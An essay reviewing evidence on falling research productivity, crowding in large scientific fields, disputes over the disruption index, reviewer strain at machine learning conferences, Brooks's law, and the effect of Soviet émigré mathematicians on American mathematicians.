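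In the 2026 appendix to the journal version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu extend the data to 2021 and find that ability fell by 52.6%. They also find that scientists and engineers in a national survey begun in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude test scores than those in a survey begun in 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s gathered about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could equally explain this last result, because inventors who need longer to reach the frontier will also have weaker early records.

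Immigration makes the estimate less certain. The estimated fall in average ability from 1970 to 2021 is 37.6% if immigrants and American-born workers have the same average ability, but 31.7% if differences between the two groups reflect ability. However, the second assumption implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than about 95% of American-born workers, which Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible.

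Dividing spending by wages was meant to account for differences in ability, but Ekerdt and Wu point out that it doesn't if the average wage falls along with average ability. Suppose that 100 researchers earn $100,000 each, and another 100 who are half as able join them at $50,000 each. Total pay is $15 million, which would buy 150 researchers of the original standard. But dividing it by the new average wage of $75,000 gives 200, the same as the unadjusted headcount. Bloom and colleagues divide by the average earnings of all male graduates, which have the same problem if graduates in general became less able. They recognised this risk and repeated their calculations with national income per person instead, with similar results. That check doesn't settle the matter, since income per person isn't the wage of a graduate of fixed ability either.

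### What the composition effect does to the forecast

The distinction matters for forecasts because a composition effect is temporary. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if growth in the number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas. If researchers remain a constant share of the population, the growth equation then gives

long-run growth rate = λ × (population growth) / β

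A lower λ or a higher β permanently reduces this rate. The composition effect does not change it, because a growing population can keep producing more researchers of the same average ability.

Ekerdt and Wu illustrate the effect of adjusting for researchers' ability with an example in which total factor productivity grows at 1.5% a year and the number of researchers at 2.6%. With λ = 1 and no change in ability, β must be about 1.7. If ability instead falls by 49% over 57 years, or about 1.2% a year, research labour adjusted for ability grows by only about 1.4% a year, and β is about 0.93. With the population growing by 1% a year, the forecast growth in income per person is 0.58% a year using the first value of β and 1.08% using the second. The ratio between incomes in the two forecasts would double about every 138 years.

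Ekerdt and Wu's correction improves the outlook, but a β of 0.93 still means that ideas get harder to find and that more researchers are needed. The research productivity of a workforce of constant ability would fall by about 1.4% a year. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth in this model would eventually approach zero with either value of β.

### Are ideas scarcer, or do they add less to growth?

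In 2025 the economist Teresa Fort and her co-authors argued that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find. They object to what Bloom and colleagues measure. Growth statistics reflect an idea only after companies have adopted it and it has raised output. If companies adopt new methods more slowly, or if labour and capital stay with inefficient firms, growth can be lower even when researchers are as inventive as before. An economist who uses growth to measure ideas would then report a fall in research productivity.

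The objection is strongest for the whole economy, where many things besides research affect growth. Bloom and colleagues themselves ask how much growth in total factor productivity comes from innovation and how much from moving resources between firms. The objection also applies partly to their crop figures, because they use the yields that farmers achieved, which depend on weather and fertiliser use as well as on seeds.

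The argument that Fort and her co-authors make about the American economy has much less force for chips. The number of transistors on a chip is a technical achievement of the people who design and manufacture it, and that number kept growing at the same percentage rate while research effort rose 18-fold. Even if they are right about the economy, the chip industry still needed many more researchers to keep up its pace.

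### Mature industries and young fields

In a mature industry, then, a constant number of researchers will probably produce a smaller percentage improvement each year. Adding researchers can still speed up progress. If λ is 0.75, a chip industry with 10% more researchers would improve chip density about 7% faster in the short run, no matter how far average research productivity had fallen since 1971.

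A young field may be in a better position because newcomers have less to learn before they reach the frontier, and because nobody has yet worked through the easier problems. The medical data are weak evidence for this. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. An MIT Sloan article on the study quotes the economists' suggestion that new ideas may get easier to find at first, at least in some areas. But cancer research was already an old field in 1975, so youth alone can't explain the rise. The rise is better evidence that a new line of treatment or method of detection can temporarily reverse a decline in research productivity.

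Ekerdt and Wu's composition effect may also be weaker in a small field. American research as a whole could expand only by drawing on a much larger part of the population, whereas a field of 200 people can grow tenfold and still employ a tiny fraction of the country's graduates. It could do so without lowering its standards if enough able people want to join and the field can recognise them. Even then, average ability will fall if the founders were exceptional and the recruits are only very good.

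A young field may do worse if it grows quickly. Research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year, which gave companies time to train people and find separate problems for them to work on. A field that doubles in a year or two has much less time for either, and over so short a period λ matters more than β.

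## Crowded fields and the fate of new ideas

When a field grows tenfold, it has ten times as many papers but also ten times as many readers, so the average paper can have as many readers as before. But nobody can read ten times as much, so each researcher sees a smaller fraction of the new work, and any two researchers have fewer new papers in common. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this makes it harder for new ideas to displace old ones. They studied 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, and the 1.8 billion citations among them, across 241 Web of Science subject categories.

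### Overload and interference

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. In the first, overloaded readers and journal reviewers judge a new paper by its resemblance to well-known papers rather than on its merits. An idea that resembles nothing familiar is therefore less likely to be published, read or cited. Authors learn to present their work as an extension of famous papers and to avoid ideas they can't present that way. Each new paper then adds citations to the same few classics.

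The other mechanism could operate even if readers judged every paper fairly. An idea usually spreads from a small group, as a few people cite it and then some of their readers do too. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, a single one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small avalanches run into each other and none travels far. Similarly, when many new ideas arrive together, a few neighbouring groups may adopt each one without the whole field becoming familiar with it.

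### What changes as a subject grows

The table gives Chu and Evans's estimates for subjects of different sizes. The first row shows how closely the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year matches their ranking in the next, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Papers per year in the subject | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year correlation of the 50 most-cited papers | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
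| Share of papers scored as disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of papers scored as highly disruptive | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | – | under 1 year |

Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, 11.9% at 50,000 and 16.7% at 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to slightly over 20%. In the largest subjects, the most-cited papers receive as many citations each year as the year before, while yearly citations fall by about 17% for papers just outside the top 1% and by about a quarter for those further down.

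Some of the rise in the correlation is probably statistical. In a small subject, the leading papers might each receive about ten citations a year, and random variation of three either way is enough to change their ranking. With a thousand citations each, the variation is about 32, or 3%, so the ranking would be steadier even if researchers' habits had not changed. But this doesn't explain why, within the largest subjects, the leading papers keep their citations while others lose theirs.

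The last row of the table, which covers papers from 1980, is relevant to how ideas spread. If a paper becomes one of the most cited in its subject within a year, readers can't have found it gradually by following references from one paper to the next. Chu and Evans conclude that papers in large subjects now rarely become famous this way.

### The disruption score

The disruption score measures whether later researchers who use a paper still cite the work that it built on. It depends on three counts of later papers:

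- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 20 later papers cite a paper but none of its references (F), 10 cite both the paper and its references (B), and 70 cite only its references (R). The paper's score is (20 − 10) / 100 = 0.1. A positive score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it added to that work. Chu and Evans count a paper as disruptive if its score is above zero, and as highly disruptive if its score is at least 0.0256, the cutoff for the top 5%.

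The score is not independent evidence of a frozen canon. If everyone in a large subject cites the same classic paper out of habit, most papers that cite a new article will share at least one reference with it, and its score will be negative even if its idea was original. Longer reference lists also lower scores, because they make a shared reference more likely. *The Memory of Science* (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the number of references per paper in the natural sciences grew by 1.8% a year from 1965 to 2012, a rate that doubles it about every 39 years.

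Larger subjects still produce more disruptive papers, even though the share is lower. Multiplying the shares in the table by the number of papers gives about 490 disruptive papers a year in the smallest subjects, 2,700 in the middle group and 13,000 in the largest. For highly disruptive papers, the figures are 88, 360 and 600. The first tenfold increase in size therefore adds 272 highly disruptive papers a year and the next adds 240, close to the logarithmic returns described earlier. If the score is a fair measure of new ideas, growth keeps producing more of them, but far fewer per paper.

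### Field size or field age?

Large subjects also tend to be old, and an old subject might have a stable canon simply because it has settled on good foundations. The causation could even be the reverse of what Chu and Evans propose, with a successful canon attracting researchers and making the subject grow.

Chu and Evans tested the effect of age by following each subject over time and adjusting for the calendar year (*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*). A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Growth from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would therefore raise it by 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the unadjusted figures. Field size still matters after the adjustment, but well over half of the unadjusted rise could come from age or from lasting differences between subjects.

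They also checked whether the change came from newcomers. In electrical engineering, they compared papers by the same author from times when the subject was smaller and larger. When ten times as many papers appeared each year, a citation by that author was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1% of papers. The size of the subject when an author entered it mattered far less than its size when they wrote the paper. Experienced researchers therefore changed their citation habits too, so the arrival of newcomers doesn't fully explain the concentration of citations.

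*Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes a simulated community in which each reader has time for 120 papers. When the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, citations became more unequal and matched the quality of papers less closely, but turnover in citations rose by 26%. This supports the idea that overload changes how people cite. But if real communities behave like the simulated one, limited reading time is not enough to keep the classics in place. Something else must do so, such as authors' habit of citing them to show where their work belongs.

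A more basic objection is that a Web of Science subject may be too large a unit. Most electrical engineers follow a specialty rather than all 100,000 papers published in their subject each year. A subject of that size could consist of a hundred specialties with 1,000 papers each, and new papers could be replacing the classics in every specialty at a healthy rate. The subject's most-cited papers would then be the ones that every specialty uses, which often describe methods. In molecular biology, the most-cited paper every year since 1982 has been a 1976 description of how to measure small quantities of protein. Chu and Evans concede that one could hardly call molecular biology stagnant, but reply that journals, university departments and reading lists follow the boundaries of subjects, so a subject's canon still shapes careers. They could not sort papers into specialties reliably enough to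 test the objection.

Other data show that new papers in a growing literature do get noticed. Pan and colleagues found that the share of natural science papers with no citations after five years fell from roughly 30% for papers published in 1980 to 10% for those published in 2005. Citations also became more equal among papers from the same year. These findings are compatible with Chu and Evans's results, because Chu and Evans counted citations to papers of every age. A typical new paper can gain a few citations while the oldest classics remain the most cited.

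### Is the decline in disruption real?

The disruption score became widely known through a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that average scores had dropped by around 90% in research published between 1945 and 2010 (Curry and Waltman, 2026, *Disruption eruption*). Critics have since argued that errors in the data produced most of the drop.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that average scores fell because databases became more complete. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because both B and R are zero. They found 972,161 papers with the maximum score that a software bug had hidden from the 2023 study's charts. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. They also checked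 the originals of 100 papers that another database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' database is at fault. They found that 20% of the records they could match were editorials, reviews, books and other items that are not research articles. The full sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics checked, 48 also appear in Web of Science, which records the references correctly for 45. Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, to the Web of Science data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

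They describe this as a large fall, roughly equal to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. But in the 2023 study the average fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so about four fifths of the original decline disappears once the model allows for missing references and changes in citation habits. When *Nature* published both sides in August 2026, the critics claimed in their new title only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, VUB in Brussels, nevertheless announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while Park's institution, INSEAD, announced that the decline remains large.

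Evidence other than citation data also supports some decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. A few of them use no citations and instead measure the similarity of car models or Japanese woodblock prints. However, Park, Leahey and Funk co-authored the list, and many of the studies draw on the same few databases. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) rejects the score as a measure of innovation.

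Missing references could also distort Chu and Evans's comparison, because subjects were smaller in the decades when records were poorest. Any papers with missing references in their data would inflate the share of papers rated disruptive in small subjects. I would put more weight on their results about the concentration of citations, which don't depend on the disruption score.

Wu and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the exceptions, because one study found that research in the field became more disruptive after 2014. The field was growing quickly then, so by Chu and Evans's argument its research should have become less disruptive. Neural networks were also replacing older methods across the field, and a change that large may have outweighed the effect of crowding. Another study they list found that artificial intelligence patents became less disruptive over the past two decades.

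### Machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The most prominent are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Volunteers, many of them also authors, review the submissions. More senior volunteers, called area chairs, weigh the reviews and recommend which papers to accept.

Submissions to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have risen steeply. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 9,467 for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025. ICML submissions rose from 5,513 in 2021 to 12,107 in 2025, according to figures and an organisers' email in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* The 2025 figure excludes papers that the organisers rejected without review. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions for 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. ICLR received roughly 11,600 for its 2025 meeting and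 more than 19,000 for 2026.

These figures overstate the number of different papers, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of acceptance and authors never gave up, the average paper would need four attempts. If researchers wrote 5,000 new papers for each conference, they would then make 20,000 submissions to each one.

Two experiments at NeurIPS measured how consistently reviewers choose papers. In 2014, the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers, so this meant that each rejected about half of those the other accepted. In 2021, the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 203, or 23%, and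 each again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions with the same acceptance rates would have produced disagreement on more than a third of the papers.

Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, from 1,678 to 9,122, but decisions became no less consistent. This is good evidence that a conference can grow a great deal without its decisions becoming more arbitrary, although they were already quite arbitrary. When Cortes and Lawrence later traced the 2014 papers, they found that reviewers' scores predicted citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. The reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best.

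Neither experiment tested whether reviewers are biased against new ideas, and two committees with the same bias would agree with each other. If reviewers err at random, an unusual paper has the same chance of acceptance as a conventional one of equal quality, and its authors can resubmit it a few months later. Chu and Evans's overload mechanism requires reviewers to reject unusual papers more often than conventional ones.

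### The shortage of experienced reviewers

NeurIPS has found enough reviewers and area chairs. In 2025, it had 20,518 reviewers, almost one per submission, so at four reviews per paper the average reviewer would have had about four to write. It also had 1,663 area chairs, or one for every 13 papers. But it had to recruit more area chairs from people who had nominated themselves, so more of them were new to the job. Su and Su also report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. When a field doubles in two years, at least half its members have less than two years' experience, however many of them agree to review.

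The NeurIPS organisers describe other ways growth has made reviews noisier. New topics attract papers before there are many experts to judge them, and even experienced reviewers may not know the subject. Because some groups had colluded to review one another's work, the organisers now rely less on reviewers' requests for papers and more on software to match papers with reviewers, which can introduce its own errors. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end long arguments with authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private discussion with the area chair.

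The organisers nevertheless think the 2025 decisions met the standards of earlier years, and the acceptance rate of 24.5% was about the same as before. They did not repeat the two-committee experiment for those decisions, so their view of the standards is a judgement and not a measurement.

The three conferences have tried several remedies:

- **Penalties for poor reviewing.** In 2025, NeurIPS allowed its chairs to withhold reviews from authors who were late with their own. It also rejected papers in 11 cases where a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ICML adopted similar penalties for 2026.
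- **Rewards.** ICML offered free registration in 2026 to the top 25% of its reviewers.
- **Authors' own rankings.** ICML asked authors with several submissions to rank them. A large gap between an author's ranking and the reviewers' scores tells the area chair to look at the paper more closely.
- **Rules on AI assistance.** Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, set out two policies. One bans reviewers from using language models, and the other allows limited use if the authors consent.
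- **Limits on submissions.** For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, and at most one if the author has never published at a major conference in artificial intelligence or a related field.

Penalties can make reviewers more careful but not more experienced, and enforcing them takes work. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers had broken the rules on language models. Authors' rankings of their own papers are more promising in one respect, because they add information from people who know the papers well without taking more of the reviewers' time. But they can't help when an author submits only one paper, as many newcomers do.

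ICLR's limits directly reduce the reviewing workload. A cap of 20 papers affects only a few extremely prolific authors, but the one-paper limit applies to every newcomer. A new researcher with two good ideas must now leave one out or send it elsewhere.

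## IBM's OS/360 and the cost of coordinating more people

Researchers in a crowded field compete for the attention of people they may never meet. Members of a single project also have to fit their work together, and the best-known account of the extra work this creates comes from IBM. In 1964 the company announced a new family of mainframe computers, System/360, which needed an operating system, OS/360. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the computers' development, took charge of the software that year and left for a university post in 1965.

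At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on OS/360, including writers, machine operators and secretaries as well as programmers. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, estimates that the system took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the original estimate. Brooks had added programmers when the work fell behind, and later concluded that this delayed it further.

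Brooks turned the lesson of OS/360 into a rule, now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, and he supported it with his experience and a worked example, not with measurements. OS/360 also had other problems, including design flaws for which he took responsibility, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from the extra people.

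### Why a late recruit can slow a project

Brooks gives three reasons:

- **Training.** Someone who knows the work has to stop doing it and teach the newcomers. This cost grows in proportion to the number of newcomers.
- **Redividing the work.** A job split among three people must be split again among five. Some finished work is lost, and testing takes longer because there are more parts to join up.
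- **Communication.** People whose parts interact have to agree on how they fit together, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people.

In his example, three programmers expect to finish a job in four months, but the first quarter takes them two months. If they misjudged only that quarter, 9 person-months of work remain, and they would finish at the end of month five, a month late. Their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete 2 person-months of work. The five people then have one month to do the remaining 7 person-months of work, so they miss the deadline.

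However, five people can do 7 person-months of work in 1.4 months, so the project would still finish about two and a half weeks sooner than with the original three. The recruits would make it later only if redividing the work, extra testing and communication added more than 3 person-months. Brooks supposes that these add about 3 person-months, and concludes that the project would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

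The effect of training recruits depends on how much work is left. A month of training would alone cancel everything the recruits contributed if the original three had only a month and a half of work left, but it would hardly matter if they had two years left.

### Counting the pairs

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Each person can pair up with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten people have 45 possible pairs and fifty have 1,225.

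Dividing the fifty into ten teams of five reduces the number of pairs to 145 if the teams communicate only through one contact each. Each team has 10 pairs, which makes 100, and the ten contacts form another 45. The table shows how much time conversation could take if everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair needs half an hour.

| Arrangement | Pairs | Weekly hours each person spends talking | Hours left for work, whole group |
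|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, all pairs | 45 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 40 people, all pairs | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 50 people, all pairs | 1,225 | 24.5 | 775 |
| 50 people in ten teams | 145 | 2 (contacts 6.5) | 1,855 |

Without teams, the group's output peaks at about 40 people, and adding ten more reduces it. In practice few people need to talk to every colleague, so the formula gives an upper limit on communication. Teams also slow some messages, since one between ordinary members of two teams has to pass through both contacts. Dividing people into teams works only if they can settle most questions inside their own team, and Brooks thought the parts of an operating system interacted too much for that to be easy.

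Brooks favoured a proposal by the programmer Harlan Mills to organise each team like a surgical team. A chief programmer designs and writes the code with a deputy, and about eight others support them by testing, building tools, editing documents and keeping records. This lets ten people work on a program without more than two having to agree on its design.

Brooks thought that OS/360, which had a thousand people working on it, was too big a job for a single small team. Ten excellent programmers would have needed about ten years to do the 5,000 person-years of work, even if each was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and easier communication made them seven times as productive again. By then the system might have been obsolete. A large team can therefore be worth its inefficiency if people need the result soon.

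### Open-source projects

Open-source software can be used to test these ideas because public online records show who changed what and when. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of changes with the number of active developers. On average, changes grew as the number of developers raised to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many changes.

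Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers may prompt one another to do more, for example when one person's change exposes an error that another person fixes. Or a larger group may be more likely to include one of the rare people who make an enormous number of changes, which can raise the average even if nobody helps anybody else. For the Apache web server, the second explanation would produce an exponent of only about 1.09, given the inequality between contributors, but they measured 1.5. The pattern could also arise because developers are busier at certain times. Before a release, more of them may be active and each may make more changes, but this would not mean that recruiting people makes everyone more productive.

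In 2016 Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reported the opposite result. They studied 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each, and counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. Doubling a team reduced the number of changes per active developer by about 15%, according to figures quoted in Maillart and Sornette's *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016). Productivity fell most in projects where developers increasingly had to build on changes by many other people, as Brooks would have expected.

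Maillart and Sornette suggested that the two groups disagreed because they had chosen different projects. Most of the 164 projects were small, and the gain from extra developers disappeared once more than 30 to 50 were active. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by applying each group's method to both sets of projects. The table shows the share of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

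| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, as published | 99% | 95% |
| Sornette's, corrected | 91% | 72% |
| Scholtes's, as published | 18% | 0% |
| Scholtes's, corrected | 43% | 19% |

The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found that Sornette's group had apparently discarded periods without a statistically clear relationship, which removed many of the weakest results. Scholtes's group had included the first days of each project, when a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes a tiny team look extremely productive. Correcting both problems halved the disagreement.

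Part of the remaining gap probably arises because the two groups defined a team differently. Sornette's method compares busy and quiet weeks within a few months, whereas Scholtes's follows a project as its membership changes over years. Scholtes's method comes closer to measuring what happens when a project recruits, although it also counts people who made one small change and left.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), a larger study from Scholtes's side, sampled projects more evenly. It covered 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people and measured output in eight ways. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling team size reduced output per member by 22% to 30%. Without adjusting for those patterns, the estimates imply a fall of 13% to 21%. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on fewer projects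 with four different data extraction tools, and output per developer fell with team size in all four cases.

But a fall in output per member is a much weaker finding than Brooks's law, which requires the whole project to slow down. In Gote and colleagues' unadjusted estimates, doubling a team still raises its total output by 58% to 74% (a λ of 0.66 to 0.80). Team size also explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member. These studies don't test Brooks's law on late projects with deadlines, where he applied it, and volunteers who choose their own tasks may need less coordination than IBM's employees did.

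### The size of a research group

A research group usually has one leader and several junior members, who often work on separate questions. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked the leaders of biology groups at British universities how many people worked with them, and counted the papers each leader published over five years. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 people, including the leader. The number of papers grew in proportion to group size raised to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more papers.

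This looks like evidence that people in large groups get in each other's way, but a straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

By this formula, a leader with 3 members publishes about 16 papers, or 4.0 per person, and a leader with 12 members publishes about 33, or 2.5 per person. The average falls even though each new member adds the same 1.9 papers in both groups. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the leader's larger contribution, which is averaged over more people as the group grows. The lower average comes from this change in the group's makeup and not from the work of coordinating more people.

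A new leader would add about five times as many papers as a new member, so Cook and colleagues recommend funding more small groups, unless junior researchers cost less than a fifth as much as leaders. They acknowledge that new leaders would probably be less able on average than existing ones, so the comparison may overstate what a new leader would add. The figure of 1.9 is also uncertain, because the best leaders may attract the most staff and would have published more anyway.

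Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether large groups are less efficient. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, lists twelve studies that each gave a single overall result for research teams. Three found diminishing returns, three increasing returns and three constant returns. Two found that productivity rose and then fell as teams grew, and one was unclear.

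### Large teams and new ideas

Large and small teams may do different kinds of work, which paper counts can't show. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; final version in *Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans compared them using the disruption score, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Larger teams' papers, patents and software had lower scores. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Large teams also tended to build on more recent and more popular work than small teams did.

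Nearly two thirds of the difference remained after controlling for author and topic. But small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. This suggests that a small team's freedom to choose an unusual question may matter more than its size.

The finding has since been disputed because larger teams cite more references, and a long reference list lowers the disruption score. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. After this correction, disruption rose with team size. It also rose on a new measure, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results.

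Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure makes almost every important paper look disruptive. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 400. Even if all 400 papers that cite the reference also cite this paper, another 600 cite it without citing the reference, so its score against that reference is positive. Most papers have many little-cited references, and these dominate the average. The original score classes 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers as developing earlier work, and the new measure classes 106 of them as disruptive.

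Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists. Larger teams were still more likely to produce work that strongly developed earlier ideas. This supports only the first half of the 2019 finding, that large teams develop ideas. The evidence is now divided on whether small teams are more likely to produce the most disruptive work.

### Adding groups instead of members

Brooks recognised that his argument depends on how much the parts of a job interact. Twice as many people can harvest a field of wheat in half the time, because they hardly need to talk to one another. Research groups that work on separate questions are more like the harvesters than like the programmers of OS/360.

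Suppose a research field has ten independent groups of five people, with 100 pairs of colleagues within the groups. If the field doubles by adding ten more groups of five, it has 200 pairs, and each researcher still has four colleagues to coordinate with. If the existing groups double in size instead, the field has 450 pairs, and each researcher has nine colleagues to coordinate with. Merging all 100 people into one project would create 4,950 pairs. So a field can keep growing by adding groups long after a single project would be unmanageable.

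Separate groups can still duplicate each other's work or use up the same easy problems, so the field's λ may be below 1 even if coordination takes almost no effort. Some questions also need a large team, for example when an experiment depends on one expensive instrument. And every new group needs someone able to lead it, who is hard to find in a young field where experienced mentors are already scarce.

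## Soviet mathematicians in American mathematics after 1991

Most fields grow by taking in beginners, which makes it hard to separate the effects of crowding from the effort of training people. But after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American mathematics gained several hundred experienced mathematicians within a few years, and they were on average far more productive than the Americans they joined. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran measured how these arrivals affected the mathematicians already there.

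### Two separate schools

Soviet mathematicians had worked apart from Western ones for decades. In a political campaign in 1936, the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin was accused of, among other things, saving his best results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost exclusively in Soviet journals and in Russian. The authorities also opened their foreign mail and restricted their travel.

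Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects, mostly because students gathered around great teachers. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow, while John Milnor and Raoul Bott led work on the topology of manifolds in the United States. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many papers overall as Soviet mathematicians. But Soviet mathematicians published 140 papers on integral equations for every 100 American ones, and only 6 papers on statistics for every 100 American ones.

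After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them (32%) settled in the United States. They were few compared with the 29,392 Americans who had published between 1970 and 1989, but many of those Americans wrote very little. From 1992 to 2008, the average émigré in the United States published 27 papers and the average American 7. The émigrés' output rose to about 12% of what established Americans published in the ten specialities where Soviet work had been strongest, but stayed below 4% in the ten where American work had been strongest.

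### How the comparison works

Borjas and Doran scored how far each American's papers before 1990 overlapped with Soviet research across 63 specialities. One score is a simple correlation. Another is an index of similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ × Σ |a − s|

Here a is the share of the American's papers in a speciality, s is the share of Soviet papers in it, and the sum runs over all specialities. Suppose an American wrote 20% of her papers in one speciality and 80% in another, while Soviet mathematicians wrote 60% of theirs in the first and 40% in the second. The shares differ by 0.4 in each speciality, so the similarity is 0.6.

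Borjas and Doran then compared how output changed from 1992 for people with high and low scores, allowing for career stage and for trends across all of mathematics. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to fall, so Americans had not chosen their specialities with the newcomers in mind. Something else could still have hurt Soviet-style specialities in the same years, but the results were similar when they allowed for a separate trend in each speciality.

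### Losses among exposed Americans

The table compares an American whose work correlated perfectly with Soviet research with one whose work was uncorrelated with it.

| Outcome after 1992 | Estimated effect of full overlap |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | −0.13 |
| Citations to each year's papers | −20 |
| Chance of moving to another institution | +17 percentage points |
| Rate of ceasing to publish | +50% |

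Over 17 years, a loss of 0.13 papers a year adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American published. Borjas and Doran present this as the effect on the average American, but it assumes full overlap, and very few Americans were close to that. Among those who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over the 17 years. The citation figure is also an extrapolation. Before 1992, the papers that the average American published in a year drew about eight citations in total, so a typical mathematician could not have lost twenty.

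From 1992 to 1999, the most exposed quarter of Americans published 21% fewer papers than expected from their earlier careers. They also wrote 15% to 18% fewer "home runs", if that means papers among the most-cited tenth of their year. Their output of papers in the top 1% did not clearly fall.

Exposed Americans who wrote papers with an émigré produced about as many home runs as before, while other exposed Americans produced fewer. Only about 6% of the most exposed group had such a co-author. The collaboration may not have caused the difference, because émigrés may have preferred to work with people whose careers were going well.

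Younger mathematicians, many of them without permanent posts, suffered most. Full overlap tripled the rate at which those with less than ten years' experience stopped publishing. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move if their university later hired an émigré, while older colleagues were no more likely to move.

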